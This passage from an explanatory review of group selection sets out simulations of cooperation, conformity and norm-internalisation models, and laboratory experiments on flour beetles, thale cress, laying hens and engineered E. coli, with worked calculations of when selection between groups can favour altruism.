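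Neither mean shows whether the groups are polarised. Ispolatov and colleagues describe "a certain degree of heterogeneity" within and between groups, and some groups are well above the average. Neighbouring groups also resemble one another, which produces patches of higher and lower cooperation, but these can form whether or not the groups in them are close to the extremes. Between splits, cooperation within a group falls whatever its starting level, so no process inside the group raises it. The groups are therefore best described as varied rather than polarised.

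Few real groups help their neighbours at their own expense, as the groups in the simulation do. Rodrigues et al. (2023) note in *The evolution of intergroup cooperation* that members of separate groups very rarely cooperate actively, and that the known cases are mostly in some primates and ants. The finding that competition between neighbours can either help or hinder cooperation probably applies more widely. Competition hinders cooperation when a successful group replaces a neighbour at random, and it can help when the weaker neighbour is the one that disappears.

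### Colonies that form by themselves

All of these simulations start with groups already in place. Rutger Hermsen built one without groups, which *Multiscale selection in spatially structured populations* (Doekes and Hermsen, 2024) describes and analyses further. Individuals live on a flat surface, where they reproduce, die and slowly move about. Each inherits a level of altruism, with occasional small mutations. Altruism lowers an individual's own rate of reproduction and raises that of everyone nearby.

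Individuals also compete for resources over a longer distance than their help reaches. If the difference is large enough, the population gathers into separate colonies. Members of a colony benefit from one another's help, while competition keeps the space around the colony nearly empty. The colonies form a regular hexagonal pattern, and in the example that Doekes and Hermsen analyse, they are spaced at 8.4 times the range of help.

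The colonies then go through a life cycle that nobody programmed:

1. A colony with a high level of altruism becomes dense, because its members all benefit from the help.
2. Mutants that help less appear in it and reproduce faster than the others, so the level of altruism falls.
3. The colony declines and dies out.
4. A nearby colony splits in two, and one half takes over the space. More altruistic colonies are more likely to split.

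Altruism persists in the population even though no colony stays altruistic for ever. The simulation started with individuals that did not help at all, and mean altruism rose over thousands of generations. Selection within colonies reduced altruism, as in the other models, but selection between colonies increased it by more. When Doekes and Hermsen moved every individual to a random position at each step, which destroyed the colonies, altruism did not evolve.

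Unlike the patches of cooperators on the crowded grid in the last section, Hermsen's colonies split and die as units. They show that group selection does not need an outside force, such as a haystack or an island, to sort individuals into groups. It does require that helping act over a shorter range than competition, which is also the condition for escaping the cancellation effect among individuals.

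Each colony loses altruism over its lifetime, so colonies at different stages of decline exist side by side, and their levels of altruism should be spread over a range. As on the grid, nothing inside a colony pushes it towards full altruism, so there is no reason to expect the levels to fall into two separate clusters.

Many populations are patchy but have no clear groups, so the two-level Price equation does not apply to them directly. Doekes and Hermsen replace the groups with overlapping circles of any chosen radius. Selection within circles is the average covariance between altruism and relative fitness inside them. Selection between circles is the covariance between their average altruism and their average fitness. These two add up to total selection. All selection is between circles when they are so small that each contains at most one individual, and within circles when they are large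 enough to contain the whole population.

Varying the radius shows at what distances selection favours or opposes altruism. In Hermsen's model, selection hindered the rise of altruism at some distances and helped it at others. Without fixed groups, the share of the change that counts as selection between groups depends on the chosen radius.

### Fog's comparison of mechanisms

Each of these simulations shows that some arrangement can sustain cooperation. Fog wanted to find out how common such arrangements are likely to be. For each mechanism, *Simulation of group selection models* maps which settings lead to takeover by cooperators, takeover by defectors, or lasting coexistence. In all of these mechanisms, inherited genes determine whether an individual cooperates.

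| Model | What helps cooperators |
|---|---|
| Selective extinction | Groups with many cooperators die out less often |
| Selective dispersal | They are more likely to provide the founders for a neighbouring empty site |
| Selective migration | They produce more offspring of both types and send out more migrants |
| Haystack | They contribute more individuals when all groups mix at the end of the season |
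| Outsider exclusion | A second gene makes members keep migrants out |
| Conformity | A second gene lowers the fitness of whichever type is in the minority in its group |
| Altruistic punishment | Individuals with a certain gene punish defectors |
| Moving territories | Groups with many cooperators win land from weaker neighbours |

Outsider exclusion starts from the weakness that migration causes in most other models. The gene for excluding outsiders can spread without benefiting the individual because it keeps competing genes out. In the simulation, it spreads once it has become common enough somewhere by chance. The gene for cooperation repeatedly appears and dies out, and spreads widely only where exclusion is already common.

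Under Kimura's condition, a > 2Nms, keeping out migrants reduces the survival advantage (a) that all-cooperator groups need. In groups of 50 (N) where migrants replace 5% of the members per generation (m) and defectors have a 2% advantage (s), a must exceed 0.1. If members keep out nine migrants in ten, this threshold falls to 0.01. Das Bairagya and Chakraborty (2026), in *Hostility prevents the tragedy of the commons in metapopulation with asymmetric migration*, reach a similar conclusion from queenless ants, in which hostility towards migrants from nearby colonies protects cooperation.

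The territory model is the newest, and Fog judges it more realistic and effective than models with fixed islands. Cooperators are willing to fight for their group and defectors are not. A group's strength depends on its size and number of cooperators, and stronger groups take land from weaker neighbours. More land supports more members, so a winning group grows until it splits. Selection can then act on chance differences between the two halves. If defectors reappear in a group surrounded by cooperative ones, its neighbours conquer it. This resembles the rule in Ispolatov and colleagues' ring model, where the weaker neighbour disappears.

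In Fog's video of this model, cooperators eventually spread over most of the land, but Fog states that the settings are unrealistic and serve only to show how the mechanism works. Fog found that under realistic conditions for humans, even this model is too weak to explain the evolution of warfare or altruism.

### Which species meet the conditions

Earlier theory makes Fog's conclusion about eusocial insects and some parasites plausible. Eusocial insects, such as ants, live in colonies where most members do not reproduce. An ant colony usually consists of close relatives and keeps strangers out, so F between colonies is high and m is low. Parasites resemble the mice in haystacks because a few founders infect a host and their descendants live together until they leave it. With two unrelated, asexual founders per host, F starts at 0.5.

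How far does Fog's opposite conclusion about humans depend on the settings? The maps themselves do not rest on any view about early humans, but one has to decide where on them humans belong. Kimura's condition is simpler than Fog's models, but it shows how much the choice can matter:

| Group size N | Migration m | Advantage of defectors s | Survival advantage that cooperative groups need |
|---|---|---|---|
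| 25 | 1% | 1% | 0.005 |
| 50 | 5% | 2% | 0.1 |
| 100 | 10% | 5% | 1 |

The required advantage rises 200-fold from top to bottom, although none of the three quantities changes by more than a factor of ten. At the top, groups of defectors could last up to 200 generations on average and still lose, compared with at most one generation at the bottom.

The Alignment Forum article *Group Selection* describes another simulation, in which a twofold change in one parameter could eliminate cooperators. Cooperators and defectors coexisted when groups had 25 members, cooperators lost 3% of their fitness, an all-cooperator group was twice as fit as an all-defector one, and migrants replaced a fifth of those who died. Doubling the group size or the cooperators' fitness loss let defectors take over completely, and halving the benefit of cooperation let them take over completely or nearly so. Doubling N,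 doubling s and halving a also have the same effect as each other in Kimura's condition.

Fog's conclusion is therefore most secure for behaviour that is very harmful to the individual, such as risking one's life in battle, in groups that regularly take in outsiders. It is less secure for behaviour that harms the individual very little, because a value of s one tenth as large allows ten times as much migration, and reasonable estimates of s for behaviour in the distant past could easily differ by that much. The cancellation effect, however, supports Fog's conclusion. Kimura's condition assumes that all groups compete with one another, so the advantages in the table may be too low where groups compete mainly with their neighbours.

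A simulation's results depend on its rules as well as its settings. In Fog's description of the territory model, the two halves of a splitting group differ by chance. If groups split along family lines instead, a given group size would be less of an obstacle to cooperation. Böttcher and Nagler found that changing only which groups die can also make cooperation much easier to establish. A search over many settings cannot rule out a combination of rules it did not include.

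Quantitative models of group selection agree less than Fog claimed. Fog was surprised that many anthropologists and psychologists in a survey published in 2023 thought group selection had contributed to human evolution, "even though all quantitative models conclude the opposite". In Traulsen and Nowak's model, however, cooperation can evolve when its benefit is only slightly above its cost, if groups are small, numerous and nearly closed to migrants. The disagreement is mainly about whether human groups ever met these conditions, which simulations alone cannot settle.

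The failure of genetic group selection is not enough to establish Fog's view that human altruism also required cultural mechanisms, because selection on individuals might have produced altruism. In *Group Cooperation without Group Selection*, Krasnow, Delton and colleagues (2015) address the usual objection to punishment as an explanation, that cooperators who leave the punishing to others do better than those who punish. They relaxed three assumptions of earlier models that they considered unrealistic for ancestral humans, and found that punishment and cooperation easily evolved together by individual selection.

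*Exploring the Evolution of Altruistic Punishment with a PDE Model* (2024) combines punishment with pairwise competition between groups, and finds that stronger punishment can either raise or lower the long-run average payoff.

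## Simulations in which people follow the majority of their group

In almost all the simulations of the last section, cooperation inside a group fell whatever level it started from, so nothing drove the groups into two distinct clusters. Copying the majority can drive them apart, because it raises cooperation in groups where most members cooperate.

*Migration, acculturation, and the maintenance of between-group cultural variation* defines *conformity* as a tendency to adopt the most common behaviour more often than random copying would. If 70% of the people a learner observes do something, a random copier has a 70% chance of doing it, which leaves the group's average unchanged, while a conformist's chance is higher than 70%.

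### How copying the majority separates groups

Suppose that conformity squares the odds of cooperating, so that a share x of cooperators becomes x²/(x² + (1 − x)²) after one round of copying. Two groups that start at 60% and 40% then move apart quickly:

| Rounds of copying | First group | Second group | F |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 40% | 0.04 |
| 1 | 69% | 31% | 0.15 |
| 2 | 84% | 16% | 0.45 |
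| 3 | 96% | 4% | 0.86 |
| 4 | 99.8% | 0.2% | 0.99 |

The mean stays at 50% throughout. With b = 0.5 and c = 0.1, selection between groups outweighs selection within them once F exceeds 0.2, which happens after two rounds.

Conformity also keeps groups different when people move between them, because newcomers take up the local majority's behaviour. If migrants, half of them cooperators as in the whole population, replace a tenth of each group after every round, the two groups settle at about 95% and 5% cooperators, with an F of 0.8, whatever their size. Drift and the same amount of migration would give an F of 0.09 in groups of 50 and 0.01 in groups of 500.

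This example leaves out the disadvantage of cooperating. Molleman, Pen and Weissing (2013), in *Effects of Conformism on the Cultural Evolution of Social Behaviour*, add it by treating conformity as a game in which each behaviour earns a bonus proportional to its share of the group. Let κ be the size of that bonus, relative to the weight people give to actual payoffs. Cooperators then gain ground when κx − c is greater than κ(1 − x), or in other words when

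x > ½ + c/(2κ)

The tipping point therefore lies above one half. With c = 0.1 and κ = 0.2, it is 75%, so a group with 60% cooperators moves towards full defection. For that group to move towards full cooperation, κ must be more than five times c. If κ is smaller than c, cooperation declines even in a group made up almost entirely of cooperators.

### Selection between groups in different stable states

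A group with a tipping point has two stable states, one cooperative and one not. In 1990 Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, who study the evolution of culture, proposed that group selection could favour one of these states over the other. In most models of group selection, cooperative groups must multiply fast enough to offset the spread of defectors inside them. Above the tipping point, however, selection within a group favours cooperation, so defectors do not spread.

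Boyd, Richerson and Henrich (2011), in *Rapid cultural adaptation can facilitate the evolution of large-scale cooperation*, restate the argument with new simulations. Their groups can follow either of two behaviours, each of which has a higher payoff when it is common. People meet, compare payoffs and tend to copy whoever does better. One set of runs had 500 groups of 100 people, and 2% of meetings were with members of other groups. Half the groups started with one behaviour and half with the other.

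When people responded weakly to differences in payoff, F fell to about 0.2 and most groups ended up with a mixture of both behaviours. F was also smaller in larger groups, as it is when differences between groups come from drift. When people responded strongly, F stayed near 0.8 in groups of any size, and the groups remained in two clusters.

Strong copying of the majority stops a good behaviour from spreading person by person. A few people in an uncooperative group may copy a prosperous cooperative group elsewhere, but they are then a minority in their own group and soon change back. Boyd and colleagues describe two ways round this problem.

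In the first, from the 1990 model, whole groups replace one another. In a simulation of 50 groups of 1,000, only one group started with cooperators. Cooperators did better than defectors in groups where more than half of the members cooperated, and worse where fewer did. Groups with more cooperators were also less likely to die out. A group of defectors had a 1.5% chance of dying out each year, and settlers from one surviving group, chosen at random, took over the empty site. F stayed at about 0.8 and cooperation spread through the population. If fully cooperative groups never die out and every other group stays close to all cooperators or all defectors, one cooperative group in 50 should grow to half of all groups in about 260 years. As in the models of group turnover, the result depends heavily on who settles the empty site. A mixture of settlers from every group would start with less than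 half cooperating and turn to defection.

Cooperation can also spread without any groups dying out, as in a model that Boyd and Richerson published in 2002. If people copy only a few neighbouring groups, the members of a prosperous cooperative group make up a large share of the outsiders whom its neighbours imitate. This can push a neighbouring group over the tipping point, and that group can then do the same for the next.

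Both processes need a first cooperative group. Drift can produce one, though less easily in large groups. Boyd and colleagues add two causes that work in groups of any size. First, people pick up several habits from the same person. If the weather changes and a village comes to depend on its fishermen, who happen to run a cooperative, others may copy their cooperativeness along with their fishing. Second, a shared experience can change the values of a whole group. Japan's defeat in the Second World War, for example, seems to have moved the country from militaristic to more pacifist values.

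Punishment can also create the two stable states, and conformity helps to maintain punishment. *Model 11*, a tutorial on the selection of groups with different cultures, gives the example of a group with two punishers, one defector and one cooperator who never punishes. After deductions for cooperating and punishing, the punishers have 0.75 each. The defector has 0.6, so punishment has removed the advantage of defecting, but the cooperator has 0.8 and does best by leaving the punishing to others. The cooperator's advantage disappears when there are no defectors to punish. According to Boyd and colleagues, even weak conformity is then enough to stop people from giving up punishment.

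### When groups mix every generation

Lehmann and Feldman (2008), in *The co-evolution of culturally inherited altruistic helping and cultural transmission*, reached the opposite conclusion about conformity. In their model, people interact in groups of N, and then all groups dissolve. The next generation inherits its behaviour from its parents and forms new groups at random. Those who carry a gene for copying then adopt a behaviour from their new group, and the rest keep the one they inherited.

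In one run, with groups of five, helping was worth 100 times what the helper gave up. A fifth of the population helped at the start and a fifth carried the gene for strong conformity, but helping died out. When carriers copied at random rather than favouring the majority, helping spread.

When 20% of people are helpers, only 5.8% of randomly formed groups of five have a majority of helpers. If everyone then copies the majority of their group, the share of helpers falls from 20% to 5.8% before any helping takes place. Conformity therefore makes these groups differ mostly by turning helpers into defectors. Groups of helpers go on to have nearly twice as many offspring as the others, which raises the share of helpers to 11%. But those offspring scatter into new groups, where they are usually in the minority again, and a generation later only 2% help.

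Unlike following the majority, copying a leader does not systematically favour the more common behaviour. If some members of each group copy one randomly chosen person, the group's members become more alike, but that person is as likely to be a helper as anyone else. In very large groups, relatedness is then roughly the square of the share of people who copy the leader. If half of them do, it is about 0.25 however large the groups are. Lehmann and Feldman found that the gene for copying gained little from the helping it made possible, so it would have to spread for some other reason.

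Boyd and colleagues do not dispute the calculation, but reply that no stable difference between groups can build up if all groups mix every generation, however strong conformity is. A group that becomes cooperative by chance has to last long enough to outlive its rivals or influence its neighbours. They make a similar reply to *Cultural Transmission Can Inhibit the Evolution of Altruistic Helping* (Lehmann, Feldman and Foster, 2008). In that paper's model, groups persist but copying is weak compared with migration, so any differences between groups come from drift and are smaller when groups are larger. On this view, the disagreement is about whether people in fact take up local behaviour faster than contact between groups mixes it. In later work, Feldman does not treat cultural transmission as generally harmful to cooperation. Cohen, Lewin-Epstein and colleagues (2021), in *Non-vertical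 cultural transmission, assortment and the evolution of cooperation*, found that copying within a generation makes it easier for cooperation to evolve, and more so if people tend to copy those they interact with.

Persistent groups alone are not enough, however. Molleman and colleagues simulated 1,000 people divided into between 10 and 200 persistent groups. People mostly learned from their own group, either by copying the majority or by imitating those with higher payoffs, and occasionally imitated someone in another group. Cooperation was more likely to spread from a single cooperator to the whole population when people conformed more often. But Molleman and colleagues argue that this was only because people then imitated successful defectors less often. Replacing payoff-based imitation with random copying helped cooperation more than replacing it with conformity did. When a cooperator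 appears in a group of defectors, conformity and payoffs both favour switching back to defection.

Conformity therefore hinders cooperation in this model compared with random copying, though not compared with always imitating the successful. The model's groups also never replace one another. Molleman and colleagues cite another simulation study in which conformity could help cooperation if whole groups replaced others, but cooperation could not evolve if it had to spread from person to person. This agrees with Boyd and colleagues' point that strong local copying protects a cooperative group but stops its behaviour from spreading to other groups one person at a time.

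Conformity may also be less able to preserve differences than these models assume. In *Norm reinforcement, not conformity or environmental factors*, Manning, Thompson and Morgan (2024) model people who combine what they observe with a bias shared across all groups. If the bias has 5% of the weight in each generation, half of any difference between groups disappears within 14 generations, and every group eventually adopts the behaviour the bias favours. Earlier work that they cite found that conformity can prevent this only if it is strong or there is no bias.

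In Manning and colleagues' model, differences between groups last if people who follow the local norm do better than those who don't, whether because of punishment, rewards or easier dealings with others. The researchers call this *norm reinforcement*.

### A minority that internalises the group's norm

Odouard and colleagues simulate conformity combined with incomplete punishment. A group withholds the benefits of cooperation from members it sees defecting, but it misses about half of all actions. They wanted to know whether people who follow the majority for its own sake, somewhat as people follow their conscience, could keep cooperation going when nobody is watching.

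In each round individuals play the public goods game, but only the members whom the group did not see defecting share the benefits. Write B for the share each of them received in the previous round, and p for the individual's chance of being seen, which varies at random between 0 and 1 and which the individual knows. It cooperates if

**pB ≥ (1 − π)c**

and does the opposite by mistake 5% of the time. The left-hand side is what it can expect to lose by defecting. The number π is its propensity to cooperate. At π = 0 it simply does whatever pays best, at π = 1 it always cooperates, and at a very negative π it never does. With B = 2 and c = 1, for example, an individual with π = 0 cooperates if its chance of being seen is at least 50%, and one with π = 0.5 if that chance is at least 25%.

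There are three kinds of learner:

- *Norm internalisers* move π towards 1 when more than half of the others in their group cooperate, and towards 0 when they do not.
- Selfish learners move π in whichever direction has recently paid better.
- Static individuals keep the same π all their lives.

In an uncooperative group, an internaliser therefore becomes an ordinary payoff maximiser. It does not defect when cooperating would pay.

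Because small changes in a simulation can alter its results, Odouard and colleagues built two simulations. The first, which they call the abstract model, has 60 groups of 35 individuals. Groups meet in random pairs, and each group fights about once in four lifetimes. The group with the higher average payoff is more likely to win, and a copy of the winner replaces the loser. In the main runs, individuals swap groups so often that half die outside the group they were born in. Groups of 35 would then have an F of only about 0.03, according to the formula for drift and migration.

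The second, the naturalistic model, starts with 10 groups of 20 on a grid of 10 × 10 squares. Individuals look for food on their own group's square or an adjacent one, and get less where it is crowded. Those who eat well survive and reproduce, so cooperative groups grow. If at least 20 members of a group are foraging on a square without a group, they form a new group there, unless another group has more foragers on that square. Groups crowd one another out without ever fighting.

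Internalisers made up 2% of the population at the start, and selfish and static individuals were equally common among the rest. In the comparison runs, unconditional cooperators replaced the internalisers. Both sets of runs included competition between groups and the withholding of benefits. One newborn in 100 received a learning style at random, so a type that died out could come back.

### What the internalisers changed

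Internalisers never became a majority. Their average share of the population ranged from almost nothing to about a third. It was about 10% at the benefit-to-cost ratios where they helped most, which were 3.5 in the abstract model and 3.25 in the naturalistic one.

Errors alone produce 5% cooperation, so Odouard and colleagues counted only cooperation above that level. At low ratios there was hardly any, and at high ratios there was plenty with or without internalisers. At ratios from about 3 or 3.25 to 3.5, including internalisers at least doubled this cooperation in most settings. Including them did not significantly lower cooperation at any ratio. Most of the increase came from the other individuals. In the naturalistic model at a ratio of 3, internalisers cooperated less than the others, but the population cooperated more when it included them.

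Groups with many internalisers clustered near full cooperation or near full defection and were slower to change. In the abstract model, groups where more than half of the members cooperated stayed that way from one time step to the next 96% of the time if over a fifth of the members were internalisers, and 76% of the time if fewer were. If these chances were constant, high cooperation would last an average of 25 time steps in the first kind of group and about four in the second. Internalisers also made it slightly harder for an uncooperative group to become cooperative.

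The slope relating each group's cooperation to its level five rounds earlier was 0.97 with many internalisers and 0.91 with few. A slope closer to 1 means that a group keeps more of its earlier level. The figure caption gives the two slopes in the opposite order, but this must be a mistake, because the same caption reports that full cooperation takes 82 cycles to fall below one half in groups with many internalisers and 8 in groups with few. The slope in the naturalistic model was also higher with many internalisers (0.95) than with few (0.92).

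In both models, cooperation in the whole population rose and fell in cycles. Periods of above-average cooperation lasted longer when there were internalisers. In the naturalistic model, very long troughs also became rare. Troughs of more than 3,000 rounds made up 3% of all trough time with internalisers, compared with 33% without them. After especially long or deep troughs, internalisers were disproportionately often the first type to rise above their own average cooperation. The abstract model did not show this pattern.

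### How a few can change the others

Withholding benefits from defectors links the internalisers' behaviour to everyone else's. As more members cooperate, a defector risks losing a larger share B, so cooperating is more often in the others' interest too.

A simplified calculation gives an idea of how strong this effect is. In a large, isolated group of payoff maximisers who make no mistakes, members cooperate when their chance of being seen is at least t = c/B. A share 1 − t of them then cooperates, and the group catches a share t²/2 defecting. Cooperation can stay at that level only if

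b/c = (1 − t²/2) / (t(1 − t))

No value of t satisfies this if b/c is below 3.41. Any cooperation then collapses, because smaller benefits make defecting less risky, which reduces the benefits further. If some of the members are internalisers who always cooperate while the majority does, the result changes:

| Internalisers in the group | Lowest b/c at which cooperation lasts | Share cooperating at b/c = 3.25 | Share cooperating at b/c = 3.5 |
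|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.41 | 0% | 50% |
| 10% | 3.10 | 56% | 62% |
| 20% | 2.70 | 65% | 69% |

In the bottom row, the other members cooperate 61% of the time at b/c = 3.5, up from 50% without internalisers. The thresholds are also close to the range in which internalisers made a difference in the simulations. The calculation therefore helps to explain why cooperation lasts longer. It doesn't explain how cooperation begins, because full defection remains stable in all three groups.

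### More extreme groups and a more cooperative population

Populations that included internalisers cooperated more, even though groups with more internalisers did not cooperate more on average and cooperated slightly less in the naturalistic model. Both can be true because selection between groups depends on how groups differ as well as on their average.

Suppose there are four groups with few internalisers, each with 20% cooperation, and four groups with many internalisers, one with 80% cooperation and three with none. Cooperation averages 20% in both sets. With b = 3.5, c = 1 and a basic payoff of 1, the average member earns 3 in the group at 80%, 1.5 in the groups at 20% and 1 in the groups with no cooperation. Under the abstract model's rules, the group at 80% wins two thirds of its fights against groups at 20% and three quarters of its fights against groups with no cooperation, and each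 victory adds another highly cooperative group to the population.

Comparing groups at a single moment is also misleading because it hides part of the internalisers' effect. Odouard and colleagues found that high cooperation tended to precede a fall in the number of internalisers, so they become scarce in the groups they have helped to make cooperative and are more likely to be numerous where cooperation has been low.

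Odouard and colleagues measured the rise in cooperation, the clustering at the extremes, the greater persistence of cooperative groups and the decline of internalisers at high cooperation. They only propose that clustering raised cooperation by strengthening selection between groups. They suggest that internalisers become common by drift when cooperation is low, because following the majority does not disadvantage them then. They reason that groups with many internalisers vary most, so one of them will probably be the first to become unusually cooperative, and group selection then spreads its behaviour.

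In the naturalistic model, internalisers often led the way out of long troughs, which fits this account. But Odouard and colleagues recorded which type of individual moved first, not whether groups full of internalisers then replaced the others. They think the abstract model lacked this effect because migrants there mix across the whole population, whereas on the grid only neighbours mix and regional differences can last. They also say that internalisers had an effect only when groups persisted and there was punishment. All the runs they list include competition between groups, so the effect of competition can't be separated from that of the withheld benefits. Running the same populations without fights or crowding between groups would be a more direct test.

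### Why each cooperative period ends

High cooperation harms the internalisers who help to maintain it. When most of their group cooperates, internalisers keep cooperating even when nobody is likely to see them, while payoff maximisers earn more by not cooperating at those times. In the simplified group with b = 3.5, c = 1 and no internalisers, half the actions are cooperative and each member's share of the benefits is 2. With a basic payoff of 1, a payoff maximiser earns 2.25 per round on average. A rare internaliser who always cooperated in such a group would earn 2, or 11% less. Internalisers therefore leave fewer offspring and become rarer.

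To explain the rest of the cycle, Odouard and colleagues propose that cooperation does not collapse at once, because the others are still cooperating and defectors still have a lot to lose. In their account, this is why internalisers' periods of high cooperation are shorter than everyone else's. If cooperation slips a little but stays fairly high, internalisers can become more common again and push it back up, which prolongs the period of high cooperation.

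When too few are left to do this, cooperation falls further. Once less than half of a group cooperates, its remaining internalisers turn towards self-interest and hasten the decline. They then behave like payoff maximisers and are no longer at a disadvantage, so drift and mutation can make them common again in some groups before cooperation next rises.

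## Experiments that select among groups

In a simulation, the programmer decides both which groups succeed and how behaviour passes to the next generation, but an experimenter working with living organisms controls only which groups succeed. Even strict selection among groups achieves nothing if new groups do not resemble the groups that founded them.

Experimenters select among groups in the same way that breeders select among individuals. They measure a trait in many groups, let the groups with the highest (or lowest) values found the next generation, and discard the rest. If the trait's average then shifts in the chosen direction, biologists say that the trait has *responded* to selection.

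### Flour beetles and cress

The biologist Michael Wade ran the first experiment of this kind in the 1970s, on the flour beetle *Tribolium castaneum*. Each group started with 16 adults. After 37 days Wade counted the beetles and founded new groups of 16, from the largest populations in one treatment and from the smallest in another. In a control treatment every population founded one successor, so only selection within populations could act. The control populations shrank from over 200 adults to about 50 in nine generations. Flour beetles eat one another's eggs and pupae, which may feed the individual but reduces the population. The two treatments that selected between populations responded within three or four generations, and at times differed from the controls by more than 200%.

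*Multilevel selection* (Goodnight, 2005) lists a dozen laboratory studies of group selection, all with a significant response. One of them, Goodnight's 1985 experiment on leaf area in thale cress, separated selection among populations from selection within them. Each treatment had nine populations of 16 plants in sterile agar. The three populations with the highest average leaf area, the three with the lowest or three random ones founded the next generation. Within each of these, the parents were the eight plants with the most leaf area, the eight with the least or eight random ones. Combining the two choices gave nine treatments, and in some of them the two levels of selection worked against each other.

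Selecting individuals for a trait could have the opposite of the intended effect. According to *Experimental studies of group selection*, plants selected individually for high leaf area ended up with less of it, and beetles selected for a high emigration rate ended up with a lower one. This is probably because these traits depend on an individual's neighbours as well as its own genes. The largest plant in a crowded dish may be the one that takes the most from the others, and its offspring then grow among other strong competitors.

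Selection between groups, by contrast, worked better than theory had predicted, often much better. Goodnight discusses two explanations that Wade proposed in 1978. One is that the experimenters kept groups intact. Most early models mixed the members of successful groups before forming new ones, whereas Wade founded each new group from a single old one. This raises F. Sixteen beetles carry 32 copies of each gene, so groups of that size formed at random from a common pool have an F of only about 0.03. If each group instead founds one successor and no beetles move between groups, drift raises F to about 0.25 after nine generations.

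The other explanation is that selection between groups can act on interactions among individuals. Goodnight tested this in 1990 by selecting whole communities of two flour beetle species. Each treatment selected for higher or lower population size or emigration rate in one of the species. The communities responded, and Goodnight then separated the species. The differences between the lines disappeared when each species lived alone. When each lived with an unselected strain of the other species, the differences in emigration returned, but those in population size did not. The change in population size therefore depended on the two selected strains living together. Selection among the individuals of one species cannot act on such a combination, because no individual carries it.

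Goodnight concludes from this that altruism can spread even when selection against it within groups is twice as strong as selection for it between groups, if it is three times as heritable at the group level as at the individual level. A trait's response to selection depends on its heritability as well as on the strength of selection, and a trait can be more heritable at the group level.

However, the beetle and plant experiments provide little direct evidence about altruism. Population size and leaf area were useful because they were easy to measure, but it is often unclear whether a high or a low value would count as cooperative. The experiments also did not produce polarisation, in which one population divides into two clusters under a single set of rules. The high and low lines moved apart because the experimenter selected them in opposite directions.

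### Hens selected by the cage

Muir (1996), in *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages*, applied the method to laying hens. Hens that share a cage peck one another, sometimes fatally, and farmers often trim their beaks to limit the damage. Muir housed the daughters of each cock together in one cage and kept or rejected the whole family.

| Selected line, in shared cages | Generation 2 | Generation 6 |
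|---|---|---|
| Hens that died within the year | 68% | 8.8% |
| Average days survived | 169 | 348 |
| Eggs per day from each living hen | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| Eggs per year for each hen housed | 91 | 237 |

Most of the additional eggs came from hens living longer. At the laying rate of generation 2, surviving for 348 days would alone have brought the total to about 180 eggs. Most of the improvement in survival had occurred by the third generation, while the laying rate kept rising.

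Muir also kept an unselected line, but housed those hens one to a cage. Their mortality was 9.1%, so by generation 6 the selected hens survived about as well in shared cages as unselected hens did alone. Muir suggests that the selected hens no longer needed beak-trimming. But because the unselected hens were caged alone, we can't tell how similar hens would have fared in shared cages in the same year. Better conditions could therefore account for part of the improvement, though probably not most of it, given how large it was.

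The breeder imposed the selection here, and also made the groups differ by housing families together. Hens with the same father but different mothers have a relatedness of one quarter. In cages of nine, for example, that would give an F of about one third, compared with one ninth for hens grouped at random. Average mortality fell to 8.8%, so the cages cannot have stayed divided into peaceful and violent ones. At most about one cage in eight could still have had the 68% mortality that was once typical.

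The biologist David Sloan Wilson tells a more dramatic version of the story in *Truth and Reconciliation for Group Selection*, an essay from ProSocial World. He says that Muir also bred a line from the most productive hen in each cage, and that egg production fell because those hens had succeeded by attacking the others. But the comparison Muir describes is with the unselected line. Wilson's version is plausible, given the plants and beetles that responded in reverse to individual selection, but the figures in the table are not evidence for it.

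### Bacteria that lose in every culture and gain overall

In the beetle and hen experiments, a person picked the winning groups. In *Simpson's Paradox in a Synthetic Microbial System* (2009), Chuang, Rivoire and Leibler instead let groups win by growing. They engineered two strains of the bacterium *Escherichia coli*. Producers make a molecule that passes through cell membranes and switches on a gene for resistance to an antibiotic. Non-producers have the resistance gene but rely on the producers' molecule to switch it on. When the antibiotic is present, the producers are therefore cooperators and the non-producers are defectors. Wild bacteria may have evolved ways to keep such defectors in check, but these strains had no evolutionary history in which to do so.

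The researchers mixed the strains in ten proportions, from about 10% to 95% producers, and grew each mixture in antibiotic for 12 to 13 hours. Non-producers grew faster within the mixtures, but mixtures with more producers grew larger. When they pooled equal volumes of the ten cultures, the overall share of producers had risen by an average of 10.5 percentage points across 19 trials. This reversal in living cells is the same as the one in the example of two groups of a hundred.

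In that experiment the researchers set the differences between cultures by hand and spread them evenly over the scale, with an F of about 0.3. They then left the differences to chance by diluting a half-and-half mixture so heavily that only a few cells landed in each of 288 small wells. The cells multiplied first without antibiotic and then with it for 12 hours, and the researchers then pooled all the wells. The share of producers rose if the average number of founders per well was low enough.

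They also repeated the cycle, starting with only 10% producers and an average of two to three founders per well. After five rounds, over 95% of the cells were producers.

This worked because each well had few founders. With an average of 2.5 per well, the first round should have about 200 wells with only non-producers, 57 with a mixture and 7 with only producers, and the rest empty. The seven wells with only producers grow the most. F is about 0.5 among the occupied wells, but would be about 0.05 with 20 founders per well.

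The wells therefore start every round polarised, with most at one extreme or the other. Pooling then removes all the differences between them and the next dilution creates new ones, but the mean level of cooperation keeps rising from one round to the next. The procedure is essentially Maynard Smith's haystack model, in which groups last for one season and then mix, with wells in place of haystacks.

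Chuang and colleagues point out that the advantage of cooperative groups disappears if cultures are left to grow until they stop by themselves. A culture that started with 20% producers then ends up about as large as one that started with 80%.

### What the experimenters supplied

In the ProSocial World essay, Wilson argues that biologists have no good reason to dismiss such experiments as artificial. The groups form much as they might in nature, and a critic who objects to one set of conditions can run the experiment under another.

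Wilson also questions whether groups need to be small, citing an experiment he ran with William Swenson. They grew thale cress in pots of sterilised soil, adding to each a few grams of living soil from one well-mixed source. Every pot therefore started with millions of microbes in nearly the same mixture. They then added soil from under the largest plants to the next set of pots, and used soil from under the smallest plants to start a separate line. Over several rounds the two lines diverged. Wilson compares this to the weather, where tiny initial differences grow into large ones.

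So large groups that start out almost identical can come to differ in ways that they pass on. This adds to the theory, in which large groups usually vary too little for selection to act on. But large groups would not necessarily come to differ in their share of cooperators too. If defectors do better than cooperators in every mixture of the two, the share of cooperators falls in all groups, whatever else happens in them.

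The experiments refute the idea that selection between groups is always too weak to have an effect, but they provide much less evidence of how often it has one in nature. In the cress experiment, two thirds of the populations died in every generation, chosen strictly by leaf area, and no plant moved from one population to another. Under Kimura's condition, a > 2Nms, any survival advantage a is enough to favour cooperators if the migration rate m is zero. The experimenters thus worked under conditions in which theory already predicts that group selection will succeed. According to *Multilevel Selection with Kin and Non-Kin Groups, Experimental Results with Japanese Quail*, most biologists consider group selection an improbable explanation of cooperation because such favourable conditions seem rare.

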